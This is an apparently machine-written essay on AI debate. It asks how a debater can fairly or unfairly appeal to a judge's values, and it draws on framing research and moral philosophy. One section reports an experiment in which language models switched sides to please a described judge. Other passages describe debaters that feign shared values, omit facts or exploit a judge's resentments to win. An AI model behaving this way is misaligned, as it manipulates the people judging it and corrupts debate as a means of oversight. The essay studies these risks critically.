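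Rawls asks for more when citizens justify political decisions to each other. He defines public justification as starting from "premises we accept and think others could reasonably accept". When reasoning from conjecture, speakers don't have to accept the premises, but they must be open about what they are doing. Rawls also doubts that officials can justify a society's basic institutions by giving each group separate reasons, because the groups would not then share a basis for accepting them. A debater would be doing something similar if it told one judge that closing the road would improve safety and told another that it would help trade. Each judge might have a good reason to agree, but they would not have agreed on why the city should close the road.

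*The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture* (Schwartzman, 2012) defends arguing from somebody else's doctrine against three worries: that it is insincere, that it amounts to cultural imperialism, and that people who do it lack the authority to say what the doctrine implies. The third worry applies most directly to AI debate. A debater may be good at predicting which words will please the judge but understand poorly what she means by "freedom". She may then defer to its account of her values because it sounds more articulate than her own.

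*Motive Matters*, an essay on liberalism and insincerity, considers people who take a defensible position on a matter where reasonable people disagree, but whose true reasons for holding it are unreasonable. Someone might oppose closing the road on grounds of trade when they really want to keep out pedestrians from another district. The argument about trade could still be sound, and a judge who rejected it because of the speaker's motive might make a worse decision.

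In AI debate, the judge usually knows that each debater is arguing to win and may not have chosen its side, much as a jury knows that a barrister speaks for a client. This provides some of the openness that Rawls wanted, but it doesn't excuse a debater that claims to have the judge's values. If a debater tells her that it cares deeply about local shops, she may infer that it has carefully examined how closure would affect them. The claim is then false evidence, and the opponent can seldom disprove it because it can't see the other debater's motives.

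A debater's indifference also affects how it searches for arguments. Someone who cares about the shopkeepers has a reason to keep looking after finding a fact in favour of closure, in case another points the other way. A debater that cares only about the verdict can stop once it has found the fact about the car park. Insincerity is therefore mainly a reason to expect a debater to leave out relevant facts, and an opponent who supplies them removes much of the harm without exposing anyone's motives.

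### Experiments on borrowing someone else's values

Psychologists call a deliberate form of this kind of argument moral reframing. The speaker defends a position by appealing to the audience's moral values rather than the ones the position's supporters normally appeal to. The best-known experiments are by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, who study political persuasion in the United States. In 2013 they compared environmental messages based on care or fairness with messages based on loyalty, authority or purity, which tend to matter more to conservatives. Other researchers made similar comparisons in later years. The messages based on loyalty, authority or purity did more to narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives. In 2015 Feinberg and Willer shifted conservatives' opinions on same-sex marriage by describing same-sex couples as "proud and patriotic Americans".

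The pollution message is a better argument than the patriotism one. Pollution contaminates water and bodies, so someone who cares about purity has a reason to oppose it, and the message draws her attention to that reason. It is less obvious that patriotism bears on who may marry. A conservative might reason that loyal members of a country deserve a share in its institutions, in which case she has learned something about her own values from the appeal. Or she might just feel warmer towards people who have been linked with the flag. The experiment would record the same change of opinion either way, so successful moral reframing does not show that the audience reasoned well.

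*Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested whether moral reframing could make liberals and conservatives less attached to their own party's candidate in the 2016 American presidential election. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (2026) found that association in discussions across a wide range of topics. This evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the technique, but more weakly, because people who already share values may be easier to persuade for other reasons.

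Reframing an argument may have less effect than some studies suggest. Baldwin and Lammers reported in 2016 that conservatives responded better to environmental messages focused on the past than to ones focused on the future, but other teams later failed to replicate some of those findings. Researchers in the field also say they have yet to properly explore how reframed arguments fare against counter-arguments. This is a large gap for debate, where an opponent responds within minutes.

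People rarely reframe arguments to fit the other side's values without prompting. Feinberg and Willer found that this held even when they offered a cash prize for being persuasive. The idea may not occur to people, or they may not know the other side's values well enough. But when participants in a later study could choose which message to promote, most picked the reframed one and said it would be more effective.

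A language model can argue from another's values if it is simply told to. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), one model tried to change another's answer to a moral problem. In one condition, the persuader could use only facts, data and research. In another, its prompt told it to work out the other model's core values from the conversation and connect its own view to them, a technique the prompt called moral reframing. The prompt didn't ask the persuader to share those values or to mention facts that counted against its view, and a debater trained to win would have no more reason to do either.

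### Models that choose the judge's side

In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, models catered to a judge without being instructed to. The researchers asked four models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) 300 questions five times each, and treated a model's most frequent answer as its own view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every question that any model answered inconsistently, which left 145. Before a model chose its side, they told it that its goal was to convince the judge described to it.

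Carro and colleagues tested whether the description made the models change sides more often, using McNemar's test, a standard check on whether a condition changes yes-or-no outcomes. The p-values were below 0.0001, so chance is a very poor explanation, although a p-value does not measure how large the shift was. The result held both in debates and in consultancy, where a single model argues its case and the judge asks questions. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often in consultancy, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debates, so having an opponent did not reliably discourage the models from siding with the judge.

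It is unclear whether this would have helped the debaters win, because the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective instead of playing the character described. Carro and colleagues leave the effect of the choice on win rates to future work. Their other results suggest opposite answers. A model that switched sides may have lost the advantage of arguing for its own view. But the judge tended to pick the same answer to a given question whoever was arguing for it. Its agreement with itself averaged 85.9% in debates where the models took turns and 84.5% where they wrote at the same time (the minimum with two possible answers is 50%). Carro and colleagues infer that its prior views strongly influenced its decisions. A debater that correctly guessed the real judge's views and could choose its side to match might therefore win often.

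It is also debatable whether a debater is wrong to choose the judge's side. If the decision is the judge's to make by her own values, then a debater that works out what those values support and argues for it is doing what the case for fairness recommends. This is hard to accept for the vindictive judge in one of the descriptions. A person like that might endorse harsh punishment at first and reject it after an hour's thought. The models chose their sides from a short description of the judge's character, which did not indicate what she would think after reflection.

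### A test for fair appeal

An appeal to the judge's existing values is fair if she would still give the same verdict after learning every fact relevant to the decision, seeing clearly which of her values the argument relies on and why the debater chose that value, and taking time to consider whether she stands by it.

The argument that most customers come on foot passes the test if it is true and the debater has left out nothing that would reverse the verdict. Mentioning the car park but not the school fails. A debater that doesn't care about shopkeepers can pass, as long as the judge wouldn't change her mind on learning that it mentioned shopkeepers because she cares about them. Describing same-sex couples as patriotic passes if the listener still thinks patriotism is relevant to marriage after seeing how the appeal works.

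Nobody can carry out the whole test, because no judge can learn every relevant fact. Researchers can carry out part of it by telling the judge what a debater left out and asking her to decide again. If the new facts change her verdict, the appeal was unfair, but it may still have been unfair if she keeps her verdict, since other facts could be missing. Because people partly construct their preferences when asked about them, a judge might also reach different verdicts after equally careful reflection, in which case the test gives no definite answer.

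The test also concerns only what the debater does to the judge. If the judge directly considers the idea that injuries to immigrants count for less and still accepts it, an appeal to that idea passes the test. The residents would need another protection, such as a rule that the city counts every injury equally, whatever the judge's values.

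## Making one of the judge's values count for more

A debater arguing to close the riverside road may have no new facts left and no hope of making the judge care more about safety than she already does. It can still win if it gets her to think mostly about safety while she decides. Political scientists have studied this kind of influence for decades, mostly in news coverage and election campaigns. They have found that it can work, that an opponent can often undo much of it, and that it tends to wear off. It is less clear whether this influence uses people's existing values or briefly changes them.

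### Three effects that look alike

The salience of a value is how much attention it gets at the moment of judgment, whatever its weight. To add salience to the weighted sum, let aᵢ be the judge's attention to each value, where 1 means she has it fully in view and 0 means she isn't thinking of it at all. Her leaning is then

L = Σ aᵢwᵢdᵢ / Σ aᵢwᵢ

When every a equals 1, the weights of 0.5 for safety, 0.3 for livelihoods and 0.2 for freedom give −0.8, as before, and the road stays open.

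Suppose the debate has covered only injuries and shops, and the judge has forgotten about freedom of movement. Her leaning is (2.0 − 1.8) / 0.8 = +0.25, so she is about to close the road. The debater who wants it kept open points out that people drive along it to visit their families. Once she gives freedom her full attention, her leaning returns to −0.8. Anything above a fifth of that attention would have been enough to change her mind. Her verdict now fits what she cares about, because the debater reminded her of a value she was neglecting.

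Now suppose she starts with all three values in mind, and the debater for closure talks about the cyclist's death until she gives the two values other than safety only two-thirds of their usual attention. Her leaning becomes +0.16, the same as when safety got one and a half times its usual attention, because only the ratios of attention between her values matter. The debater has crowded out her other values, and the effect lasts only while she is distracted from them.

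A debater might also permanently raise the weight the judge gives to safety. With the lasting weight of 0.65 from the earlier example, her leaning is +0.65 even when she considers everything.

Someone who saw only the speeches and the verdict could not tell these effects apart. The same speech can also affect judges differently. The story of the cyclist may restore the balance for a judge preoccupied with the shops, but crowd out other considerations for one who cycles to work and was already thinking about collisions.

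### One rally, two news stories

Framing means presenting an issue so that it seems to be about one thing rather than another. Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997), in *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, showed people one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a question of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who watched the free speech story were more tolerant of the Klan. A second experiment using a simulated electronic news service produced the same result.

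The researchers also tested whether each story worked by making its own value easier to call to mind, which psychologists call accessibility and often measure by how quickly people respond to related words. The story people saw did not change the relative accessibility of free speech and public order, but it did change how important they thought public order was. People seem to have had both values in mind whichever story they saw, and to have disagreed about how much public order should count.

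*Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects*, a companion paper the same researchers published that year, distinguishes framing from persuasion that changes beliefs. Most adults already know that a Klan rally is a form of speech and that it may turn violent. A frame can affect which of those facts they treat as decisive without telling them anything new. In practice the two can overlap, because a news story about disorder may also convince viewers that disorder is likely. The equivalent in the road debate would be a change in the judge's estimate of the safety gain.

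These results don't fit well with the simple account of crowding out. If attention means how readily a value comes to mind, Nelson and colleagues found an effect on judgment without a matching effect on attention. A judge could have the shops clearly in mind throughout the debate and still come to feel that the case is really about safety.

### Taking emphasis as a clue

Research on priming, which here means changing the standards people use to evaluate something, ran into a similar problem. In *News That Matters* (1987), Shanto Iyengar and Donald Kinder described experiments in which they showed people newscasts they had edited to include extra stories about a particular problem, such as inflation or weak national defence. Afterwards, people's ratings of how the president had handled that problem counted for more in their overall ratings of him. The usual explanation was that the coverage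 made the problem come to mind more easily.

In 2000, Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick reported experiments in which accessibility did not account for priming. The effect appeared mainly among politically knowledgeable people who trusted the news media. These people seem to have inferred from the coverage that the problem was important, which looks more like taking advice than being distracted.

Gabriel Lenz raised a more basic doubt in 2009, when he used surveys that had interviewed the same people more than once to reanalyse four supposed cases of priming and found little evidence of it. People had learned from the campaign where their preferred party or candidate stood, and many had then adopted that position. Their views on the issue matched their votes more closely afterwards because the views had changed, not because the issue counted for more. Researchers studying debate could also mistake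 changed views for priming. If judges' opinions about road safety predict their verdicts better after a debate, safety may have gained influence, or judges who wanted the road closed may have decided that closing it must be safer.

Miller and Krosnick's result suggests another way for a debater to mislead. A judge may take a debater's emphasis on safety as a sign that safety matters most in this case. She is using her judgment, but the sign is worthless, since the debater may have picked safety only because it was the value most likely to win.

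### When the judge hears both frames

In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing* (2004), Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault objected that most framing experiments let people hear only one side. Their own survey asked whether a hate group should be allowed to hold a political rally. 85% of people were in favour when the question first mentioned the importance of free speech, but only 45% were when it first mentioned the risk of violence. People who heard both considerations tended to choose in line with their own principles. Sniderman and Theriault concluded that one-sided experiments overstate how easily framing sways people in a real political argument.

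This is encouraging for AI debate, which always provides a second side. Suppose that, in the weighted sum, the debater for closure doubles the judge's attention to safety. Its opponent can keep the road open without matching this exactly, by raising her attention to livelihoods and freedom to more than about 1.43 times its usual level.

The opponent still has to say something that holds the judge's attention. Dennis Chong and James Druckman (2007) tested how adults and students responded to competing frames about proposals to manage urban growth and an extremist group's right to hold a rally. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, and competition changed the influence of framing but didn't eliminate it. So repeating the story of the cyclist may have less effect than the model's smooth multipliers suggest, while one strong speech could outweigh several weak replies.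 Chong and Druckman call a frame strong if people find it compelling. They caution that a strong frame need not be a better argument and may rest on exaggeration or prejudice.

A frame's effect can also depend on who the speaker is. Hartman and Weber's *Who Said What?* (2009) also used a Klan rally, in experiments with 274 and 259 participants. Among people who identified strongly as liberals or conservatives, the frames had an effect only when the speaker's ideology matched their own. The results were mixed when people heard competing frames at the same time. A debater that sounds like the judge's political allies might therefore make its chosen value count for more, and an opponent's equally good reply might not restore the weight the judge gave to other values.

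Timing affects how well the second side can counter the first. In a later pair of experiments, Chong and Druckman (2010) found that competing messages cancelled out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. People who had processed the information deliberately instead held on to the opinions they had formed first. A debate that finishes in one sitting is closer to the case where the messages cancel out. If a judge reads the opening statements on Monday and the replies on Friday, the last speaker may have an advantage that has nothing to do with the arguments.

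Fading may also depend on what people do in the meantime. Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012), in *A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability*, let participants choose their own information during an experiment on health care policy that ran over time. In sharp contrast to the earlier results, people stuck to the opinion they had formed from the first frame and rejected later frames. A judge who goes home after the first round and reads about cycling deaths may make the effect last without further help from the debater.

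### Changing what the choice is about

The political scientist William Riker described a broader version of this strategy in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He called it heresthetic, and distinguished it from rhetoric because it doesn't require changing what anyone wants. Someone who expects to lose a vote looks for another dimension on which to present the choice, one where more voters already agree with them.

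One of his cases concerns nerve gas that the United States government planned to ship from Okinawa to the Pacific Northwest in 1970. Warren Magnuson, a senator from Washington State, opposed the shipment, but senators from elsewhere had little reason to care about a danger to his region. So he argued that the shipment would bypass the Senate's part in treaty negotiations with Japan over Okinawa. Senators who were indifferent to the gas did care about the Senate's powers, and Magnuson won.

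The debater for closure could do the same with a single judge. Suppose the city promised last year to close the road if there were any more injuries. The judge cares about officials keeping their word, but she hasn't connected this with the road. Let the new value take a share w of her total weight, with the other three keeping their proportions, and rate closure at +8 on it. Her leaning becomes

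L = −0.8(1 − w) + 8w = −0.8 + 8.8w

which is positive once w is above one-eleventh. A fairly minor value can decide a close case if the options differ enough on it.

If the promise is real and the judge thinks promises of this kind should count, the debater has helped her by raising it, and Riker's word "manipulation" seems too harsh. The word fits better when the new dimension is a pretext, as when the city's promise was a remark by a junior official that nobody relied on. The judge might then score the promise at +8 when it deserves +1, which is a false belief about the options that the opponent can correct.

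Riker wrote mostly about groups that vote, for whom the problem is worse. With three or more options and several dimensions, majority preferences can be circular, so the winner may depend on who controls the order of the votes. A single judge with settled weights has an endpoint, the answer she would lean towards with every relevant value in view, and each value the debaters add can bring her closer to it. A panel of judges may have no such endpoint, even if each of them has considered everything.

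### What AI debates do with values

The experiments on framing and priming mostly used news stories and survey questions. Li and colleagues provide some evidence about how AI systems distribute values over a whole debate. They compared human and AI-generated debates on 60 topics, mainly by measuring entropy, which is low when a speech concentrates on a few values and high when it spreads evenly over many. Human speeches averaged 1.252, while the averages for the five AI systems ranged from 1.470 to 1.553. If the formula uses the natural logarithm, these averages are equivalent to dividing a speech equally among about 3.5 values for the humans and 4.3 to 4.7 for the AI systems. The difference remained after they controlled for length, vocabulary and repetition.

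Li and colleagues also compared the mix of values in each speech with the mix in the next speech from the same side. Human debaters scored 0.831 and the AI systems scored between 0.915 and 0.952, where 1 means an identical mix. From opening to closing, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly changed their mix, but GPT-5.4 and Claude-3.6 Sonnet changed theirs about as much as the humans did. The researchers point out that a steady mix could mean that a debater is coherent or that it is failing to adapt to its opponent.

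The figures depend on an automated annotator. It found 91% of the values that human annotators identified, but about a quarter of the values it assigned were ones the humans had not identified. Those extra labels could make the values in any speech look more spread out than they are. They could explain the gap between people and machines only if the annotator made more of these errors on AI-generated speeches.

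Li and colleagues also asked 120 members of university debate teams to rate the debates without knowing where they came from. GPT-5.4 scored 6.01 out of 7 for how clearly it expressed values, compared with 5.77 for the human debates. But the human debates scored highest for focus, and when a comparison included a human debate, judges picked it as the more focused one 74% of the time.

None of this shows that AI debaters make a judge's values count for more or less. The judges were rating texts, and their ratings don't measure how much they cared about safety or tradition, what they were thinking about, or whether a debate would have changed their decision. Li and colleagues say that their measures can't replace tests of persuasiveness or debating success. The effect could go in either direction. A speech that mixes five values may be bad at making one crowd out the others, because it keeps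 mentioning them all. But a debater that repeats the same mix in every speech might gradually make that mix seem like the natural way to look at the question. The researchers also didn't train any of the systems to win a judge's verdict, and such training might teach a debater to concentrate on whichever value works best.

### Using her values or briefly changing them

There is a good case that a debater who only shifts the judge's attention is using values she already has. The judge cared about safety before the debater for closure brought it up, and if someone asked her the next day how much it matters, she would give the same answer she gave last week. People's attention also moves constantly. Someone who walks past a bakery thinks about bread, but it would be odd to say that this briefly changed their values. If every such shift counted as a value change, the judge would rarely stay the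 same judge for long, and it would make little sense to ask what the same judge would decide after reflection.

The case for calling this a temporary change in the judge's values is that safety counts for 0.6 while she is deciding, and a judge whose permanent weight was 0.6 would vote the same way for the same reasons. That judge would probably also defend her vote in the same terms. By next week the first judge will care about the shopkeepers as much as before, but that helps them little if the city has already put up the barriers.

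The rally experiments give this view some support. People came to regard public order as more important, which sounds like a change in weight. It would be easier to say that their values stayed the same if the frame had only brought public order to mind. Slovic's experiments make the view even harder to dismiss. If people work out their weights partly while they are deciding, the weight a judge has during the debate may be as real as the one she reports a week later.

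However, a person who rates public order as more important may have come to value it more in general, or she may think it matters more to this rally than she had realised. A story about disorder gives her some reason to think it matters more to the rally, even if she cares no more about public order in general. The finding by Nelson and colleagues fits either interpretation, and a single importance rating can't show whether the change would last.

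On balance, it still seems better to say that a debater who shifts the judge's attention is using her existing values, since a reminder can undo the shift. This classification would be wrong if she considered all her values again and still gave safety the extra weight. But it doesn't make the debater's conduct any fairer. If the judge would reject the verdict with all her values in mind, the debater has exploited her, however briefly the effect lasted.

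### Tests that separate the effects

Researchers can check this by changing the conditions under which a judge decides, for example by reversing the order of the speeches. Suppose the last speaker raises the judge's attention to the value it stresses by half. When the debater for closure speaks last and stresses safety, her leaning is +0.16. When its opponent speaks last and stresses livelihoods, her leaning is −1.48, so the order alone decides the verdict. If she has learned that most customers come on foot, which reduces the harm to livelihoods to −2, her leanings are +1.12 and +0.09 for the same two orders, and she closes the road either way.

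If the verdict changes when the speaking order is reversed, that is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that attention was the cause, since the last speaker also benefits from getting no reply. Even a verdict that stays the same may result from crowding out, if one story is so vivid that it dominates whether the judge hears it first or last.

Another test is to show the judge a list of all the relevant values, with each debater's best claim about each one, and ask her to decide again. If she was neglecting the shops because her attention was on other values, she should return to −0.8. The researchers need to make the list carefully, because it is also a frame. For example, splitting safety into the safety of cyclists, pedestrians and children would probably make safety count for more.

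They can also ask for a second judgment after a week or two. The table shows what the weighted sum predicts for the same judge after three different debates, each of which has one of the three effects.

| | Before, without a list | Before, with a list | At the verdict | Two weeks later, with a list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder about freedom | +0.25 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Crowding out by safety | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.16 | −0.8 |
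| Lasting new weight on safety | −0.8 | −0.8 | +0.65 | +0.65 |

The delay alone would not distinguish a reminder from a lasting new weight, because the verdict would last in both cases. Researchers can tell them apart using the judgment made with a list before the debate, which shows what a reminder alone would produce. But a judge who has seen the list no longer needs the reminder, so researchers would have to give the list to one group of people and show the debate to another. With an AI judge, they could use the same model for both, starting it afresh each time.

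The main difficulty with the delayed judgment is that the judge may remember voting to close the road and repeat her vote to be consistent, even if she has forgotten her reasons. The people in Chong and Druckman's experiments who had thought carefully kept their early opinions, but this could have happened without any change in their values. Asking the judge about a different road two weeks later, with new figures for injuries, trade and detours, would help because she would have no old verdict to repeat. A lasting weight of 0.65 on safety should affect that decision too.

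## How an argument can change what a judge values

Suppose the judge still gives safety a weight of 0.65 when she decides about a different road two weeks after the debate. Her values have changed, but the cause may have been the debater's enthusiasm, or nearly hitting a cyclist on her way home, rather than an argument. Philosophers have disagreed for almost three centuries about whether reasoning can change what a person values for its own sake. If it can, exploiting a judge's values is harder to distinguish from changing them than it first seems.

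### Whether reasoning can reach a final value

The philosopher David Hume held, in "Of the influencing motives of the will" in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that an argument cannot change what a person values. Reason can discover that one thing causes another, but this doesn't motivate someone who cares about neither. A man who wants a piece of fruit because he expects it to taste good will stop wanting it once he learns that it doesn't. Reasoning has corrected his belief, and he loses the desire as a result. Hume thought that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, does not represent anything and so can't be true or false. We can call it unreasonable only if it depends on a belief in something that does not exist, or if it leads us to choose means that won't achieve our end. Otherwise, even preferring "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" is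 not contrary to reason.

Both of those faults concern the judge's beliefs about the road, so a debater can correct them, for example by showing that most of the shops' customers come on foot. If Hume is right, though, no one can prove to her that livelihoods deserve a weight of 0.2 rather than 0.3. She may feel that she worked out the weight by reason alone, but Hume points out that some passions, such as benevolence and the love of life, are so calm that people mistake them for reason.

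Charles Stevenson, in *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), used a similar view to explain how people argue about right and wrong. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in interest, which he later called disagreement in attitude in his 1944 book *Ethics and Language*. In one example, two friends disagree about whether to go to the cinema or a concert. One mentions that Greta Garbo is in the film, and the other that Toscanini is conducting. Each hopes the fact will change what the other wants. This often works, because people who want different things often believe different things.

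Agreeing on the facts doesn't always settle a disagreement about values. Stevenson imagines a sympathetic man and a cold one arguing about whether the state should pay a dole to the poor. They could know every consequence of the policy and still disagree, and then no rational method would settle the matter. But the sympathetic man might describe the sufferings of the poor so movingly that the cold man comes to feel sympathy he never had before. Stevenson saw no reason to scorn this, since he thought people's personalities can grow only through this kind of influence.

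Stevenson's distinction between giving reasons and persuading doesn't separate fair influence from unfair. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, he counted as a reason any factual statement that a speaker thinks is likely to change attitudes. His colleague Richard Brandt objected that this is too broad. A man might turn against socialized medicine because approving of it would get him expelled from his favorite club, and most people would call that irrelevant. Stevenson replied that calling a reason irrelevant is itself a moral judgement, and that he was only describing what people do. A debater could thus give the judge many "reasons" in Stevenson's sense that she would be embarrassed to have relied on.

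Moral realists reject this view because they think some things are good or bad regardless of how anyone feels about them. For them, the cold man who comes to care about the poor may have noticed something that was already true. The philosopher Brand Blanshard described a rabbit that spends days in agony in a trap. It seems absurd that its agony becomes bad only when somebody disapproves of it. The reply given in the encyclopedia is that Stevenson's theory describes what people are doing when they judge something bad, not what makes it bad.

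That seems a fair answer about the rabbit, but it doesn't address an objection that Stevenson himself raised on the realist's behalf. The objection is that people who ask whether something is good want a truth to guide their interests, and Stevenson offers them only influence. He replied that he could not find any such truth, or even understand what it would be about.

If the realists are right, some value change is a kind of discovery, and the judge could learn that a child's life counts for more than she had supposed, much as she could learn the number of collisions. She still would not have a way to check a debate, because seeing the truth about how much safety matters might feel the same to her as being talked into valuing it more, and each debater would claim that she had seen the truth of its side. Hume, Stevenson and the realists can all agree that people's values change after somebody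 speaks to them. Looking at what a debater might say helps show how much of that change is reasoning.

### Routes to a changed value

A debater can show the judge that two of her commitments conflict. Suppose the judge supports a ban on smoking in cafés because she thinks nobody should have to accept danger for someone else's pleasure. The debater arguing for closure asks why people on foot should accept danger for the convenience of drivers. If the judge cares less about drivers' freedom from then on, she has changed her values to fit a principle she already held.

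If the judge's other weights and her beliefs stay the same, her weight on freedom must fall a long way, from 0.2 to below 0.04, before she votes to close the road. She may also conclude that she ought to value something without coming to value it, a distinction Agnes Callard (2018) draws in *The Problem of Self-Creation*. A woman may realize that her concern with her appearance gets in the way of her commitment to equality, decide that she ought to care less about how she looks, and go on caring just as much. The judge might likewise vote according to what she thinks she ought to care about and return to her old weights within a week.

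A debater can also try to change what a judge values by presenting a parallel case. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer imagined walking past a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost anyone would agree that they should wade in, even if it ruined their clothes. Singer argued that people in rich countries should also give money to prevent deaths from famine, because the cost to them is small in comparison and distance makes no moral difference. The debater for closure could ask the judge whether she would stop to grab a child about to step in front of a car, even if it made her late for work. She would, so the debater could then ask why she lets a few minutes of drivers' time count against the children who will step into the riverside road over the next ten years.

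She may find that she cares about those children more than her earlier answers suggested. Or she may look for a difference between the cases. Grabbing the child takes only her own time, whereas closing the road burdens other people, and a shopkeeper could lose her business. The opponent can also offer its own parallel, such as the many other roads where a child might be hurt that the judge doesn't want to close. Each debater will choose the case that produces the reaction it needs, so the weight she now gives to safety may depend on which imagined scene affected her more.

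A debater can also redefine a word that the judge uses as praise. Stevenson called this persuasive definition in a 1938 paper. ICAR's *Definition (4): Persuasive Definition* retells his example, in which one person says that a mutual friend lacks culture because he has had little education and makes only obvious literary references. The other replies that the friend is imaginative, sensitive and original, and so has a deeper culture than many educated people. The second speaker has changed what "culture" refers to but kept the admiration the word carries.

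The debater for closure might say that real freedom is not driving wherever you like but walking through your own city without fear. If the judge accepts this, she may change her estimate of what closure does for freedom from −5 to +3, which takes her leaning from −0.8 to

L = (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × −6) + (0.2 × 3) = 2.0 − 1.8 + 0.6 = +0.8

If the judge used to value drivers' choice for its own sake, she has lost one value and gained another with the same name. In the weighted sum this looks like a changed belief, because freedom still has a weight of 0.2. Drivers' choice has dropped out of the calculation, although nobody has argued that it doesn't matter. The opponent can put it back by asking her to consider the two freedoms separately. If she gives each a weight of 0.2 and divides by the new total of 1.2, her leaning is about −0.17 and the road stays open.

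Redefinition is not always a trick. The judge may compare the two freedoms and decide that the one she cares about is walking without fear. Stevenson thought much moral reform, both good and bad, depends on redefinition.

In *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch described a quieter way for a person's values to change. A woman thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds his wife noisy, undignified and juvenile, but always treats her well. In time she suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again, and comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch supposes that the daughter-in-law has by now emigrated or died, so her behaviour cannot explain the change.

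In the road debate, the judge may have thought of the shops only in terms of their income. The debater arguing to keep the road open describes a widower who goes to the same bakery every morning because the baker is often the only person he talks to. The judge then starts to care about the company the shops provide as well as their trade, and she still does after the debate. This differs from being reminded of a value she had forgotten, because she had never recognized this one and would not have put it on any list she made beforehand.

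Murdoch accepts that some people would say the mother-in-law is deluding herself. But the mother-in-law is at least directing her own attention, and she is trying to be fair. A debater directs the judge's attention in order to win, so it has no reason to mention that the widower might find more company on a street with benches and no traffic.

Finally, a debater can influence the judge's values without giving her anything to consider. Stevenson describes a mother who tells her children that they all like to be neat, hoping that saying it will make it true. The debater for closure could say in every turn that everyone who loves this city has given up defending cars, and a judge who wants to be one of those people may come to feel as they supposedly do. Repetition can even pass for an argument. If a debater says that closing the road is right, and then explains that the city has a duty to close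 it, the debater has only praised closure a second time.

### What the judge could have reached herself

Apart from simple repetition, these routes all start from something the judge already cares about. Even social pressure relies on her wish to belong. Bernard Williams's *Internal and external reasons* (1979) helps identify which of these routes give her a reason to change. He argues that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead them to it from what they already care about, and he calls such reasons internal. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and mistakes a bottle of petrol for gin. He thinks he has a reason to pour it into his glass, but he has none, because his desire for gin gives him a reason only if the bottle contains gin.

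For Williams, deliberation starts from what a person cares about, which includes loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. He counts many kinds of thinking as deliberation, such as looking for the easiest way to get something, arranging to satisfy one desire after another, deciding which of two conflicting desires matters more, or working out what would make for an entertaining evening. People can also lose their desire for an outcome, or acquire a new desire, by imagining the outcome in more detail. Williams mentions that other people may encourage this through persuasion. Deliberation can therefore add to what a person cares about or take something away.

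He contrasts this with the case of Owen Wingrave, a character in a story by Henry James. Owen's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing he cares about would lead him to enlist. The family claim that he has an external reason, meaning one that applies to him whatever his motives.

Williams's argument against external reasons starts from the idea that a reason must be able to explain why somebody acts on it. The family tradition alone can't explain why Owen enlists, because it existed when he had no wish to enlist. He would have to come to believe that it is a reason, and so acquire a new motive. A moving speech from his family might give him both the belief and the motive, but this would not show that he had reasoned correctly. For that, he would have to reach them by sound deliberation,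 which must start from a motive he already has, so the reason would have been internal all along.

John McDowell replied in 1995 that someone can come to see a matter correctly without deliberating their way to it, for example through a conversion. He may be right that some reasons are not internal, but people can still acquire lasting new values by deliberating from old ones, which is the point that matters most for debate. The judge who cares less about drivers' freedom because of her views on smoking has done this. The debater changed her values by appealing to ones she already held, which is possible because the appeal is how the argument works and the change is its lasting effect.

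A debater can exploit a judge's values and illegitimately change them with the same speech. Suppose the judge resents people from the suburbs who drive into the city and never shop there. The debater arguing for closing the road tells her only about drivers of that kind, until she stops caring whether drivers can get around. It doesn't mention that half the drivers on the road are her neighbours, a fact that would have changed her mind. This is exploitation, because the debater used a resentment she already had to win a verdict she would otherwise reject. It is also an illegitimate value change if she still doesn't care about drivers six months later and would be dismayed to learn why, but not if the effect wears off by the evening. The debater would give the same speech in either case, and might not know how long the effect would last.

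The weighted sum cannot represent this process, because it takes the weights as given. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) similarly object that expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, does not explain how reasons shape people's preferences. They add that it is unclear what it would mean for an AI system to be aligned with preferences that change.

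Williams doesn't say exactly where sound deliberation ends, and he thinks nobody can. He sees no fixed boundaries on "the continuum from rational thought to inspiration and conversion", and thinks preserving this vagueness is a merit of his theory. But the vagueness makes it harder to assess a debater's conduct. With a loose enough idea of imagination, a debater could defend almost any change in the judge's values as one she would have reached by herself.

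### Values that deliberation may not reach

Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson that seems to rule out any deliberate change of values. If a person's new value follows from her old ones, she has not really changed, but only worked out what she was already committed to. If it doesn't follow, it came from chance or outside influence, so the change was not her own doing. In a debate, every supposed change in the judge's values would then be either an appeal to values she already had or something that merely happened to her.

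In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul describes choices in which a person's existing values can't guide her well. Paul imagines a chance to become a vampire. Friends who have done it say they love their new lives but that no human could understand why. Nobody can know in advance what being a vampire is like, and becoming one would change what they care about. Paul thinks having a first child is similar, because prospective parents can't properly assess the experience beforehand and will judge it afterwards by values they don't yet have. She suggests that they can still choose rationally by asking whether they want to discover what that life is like.

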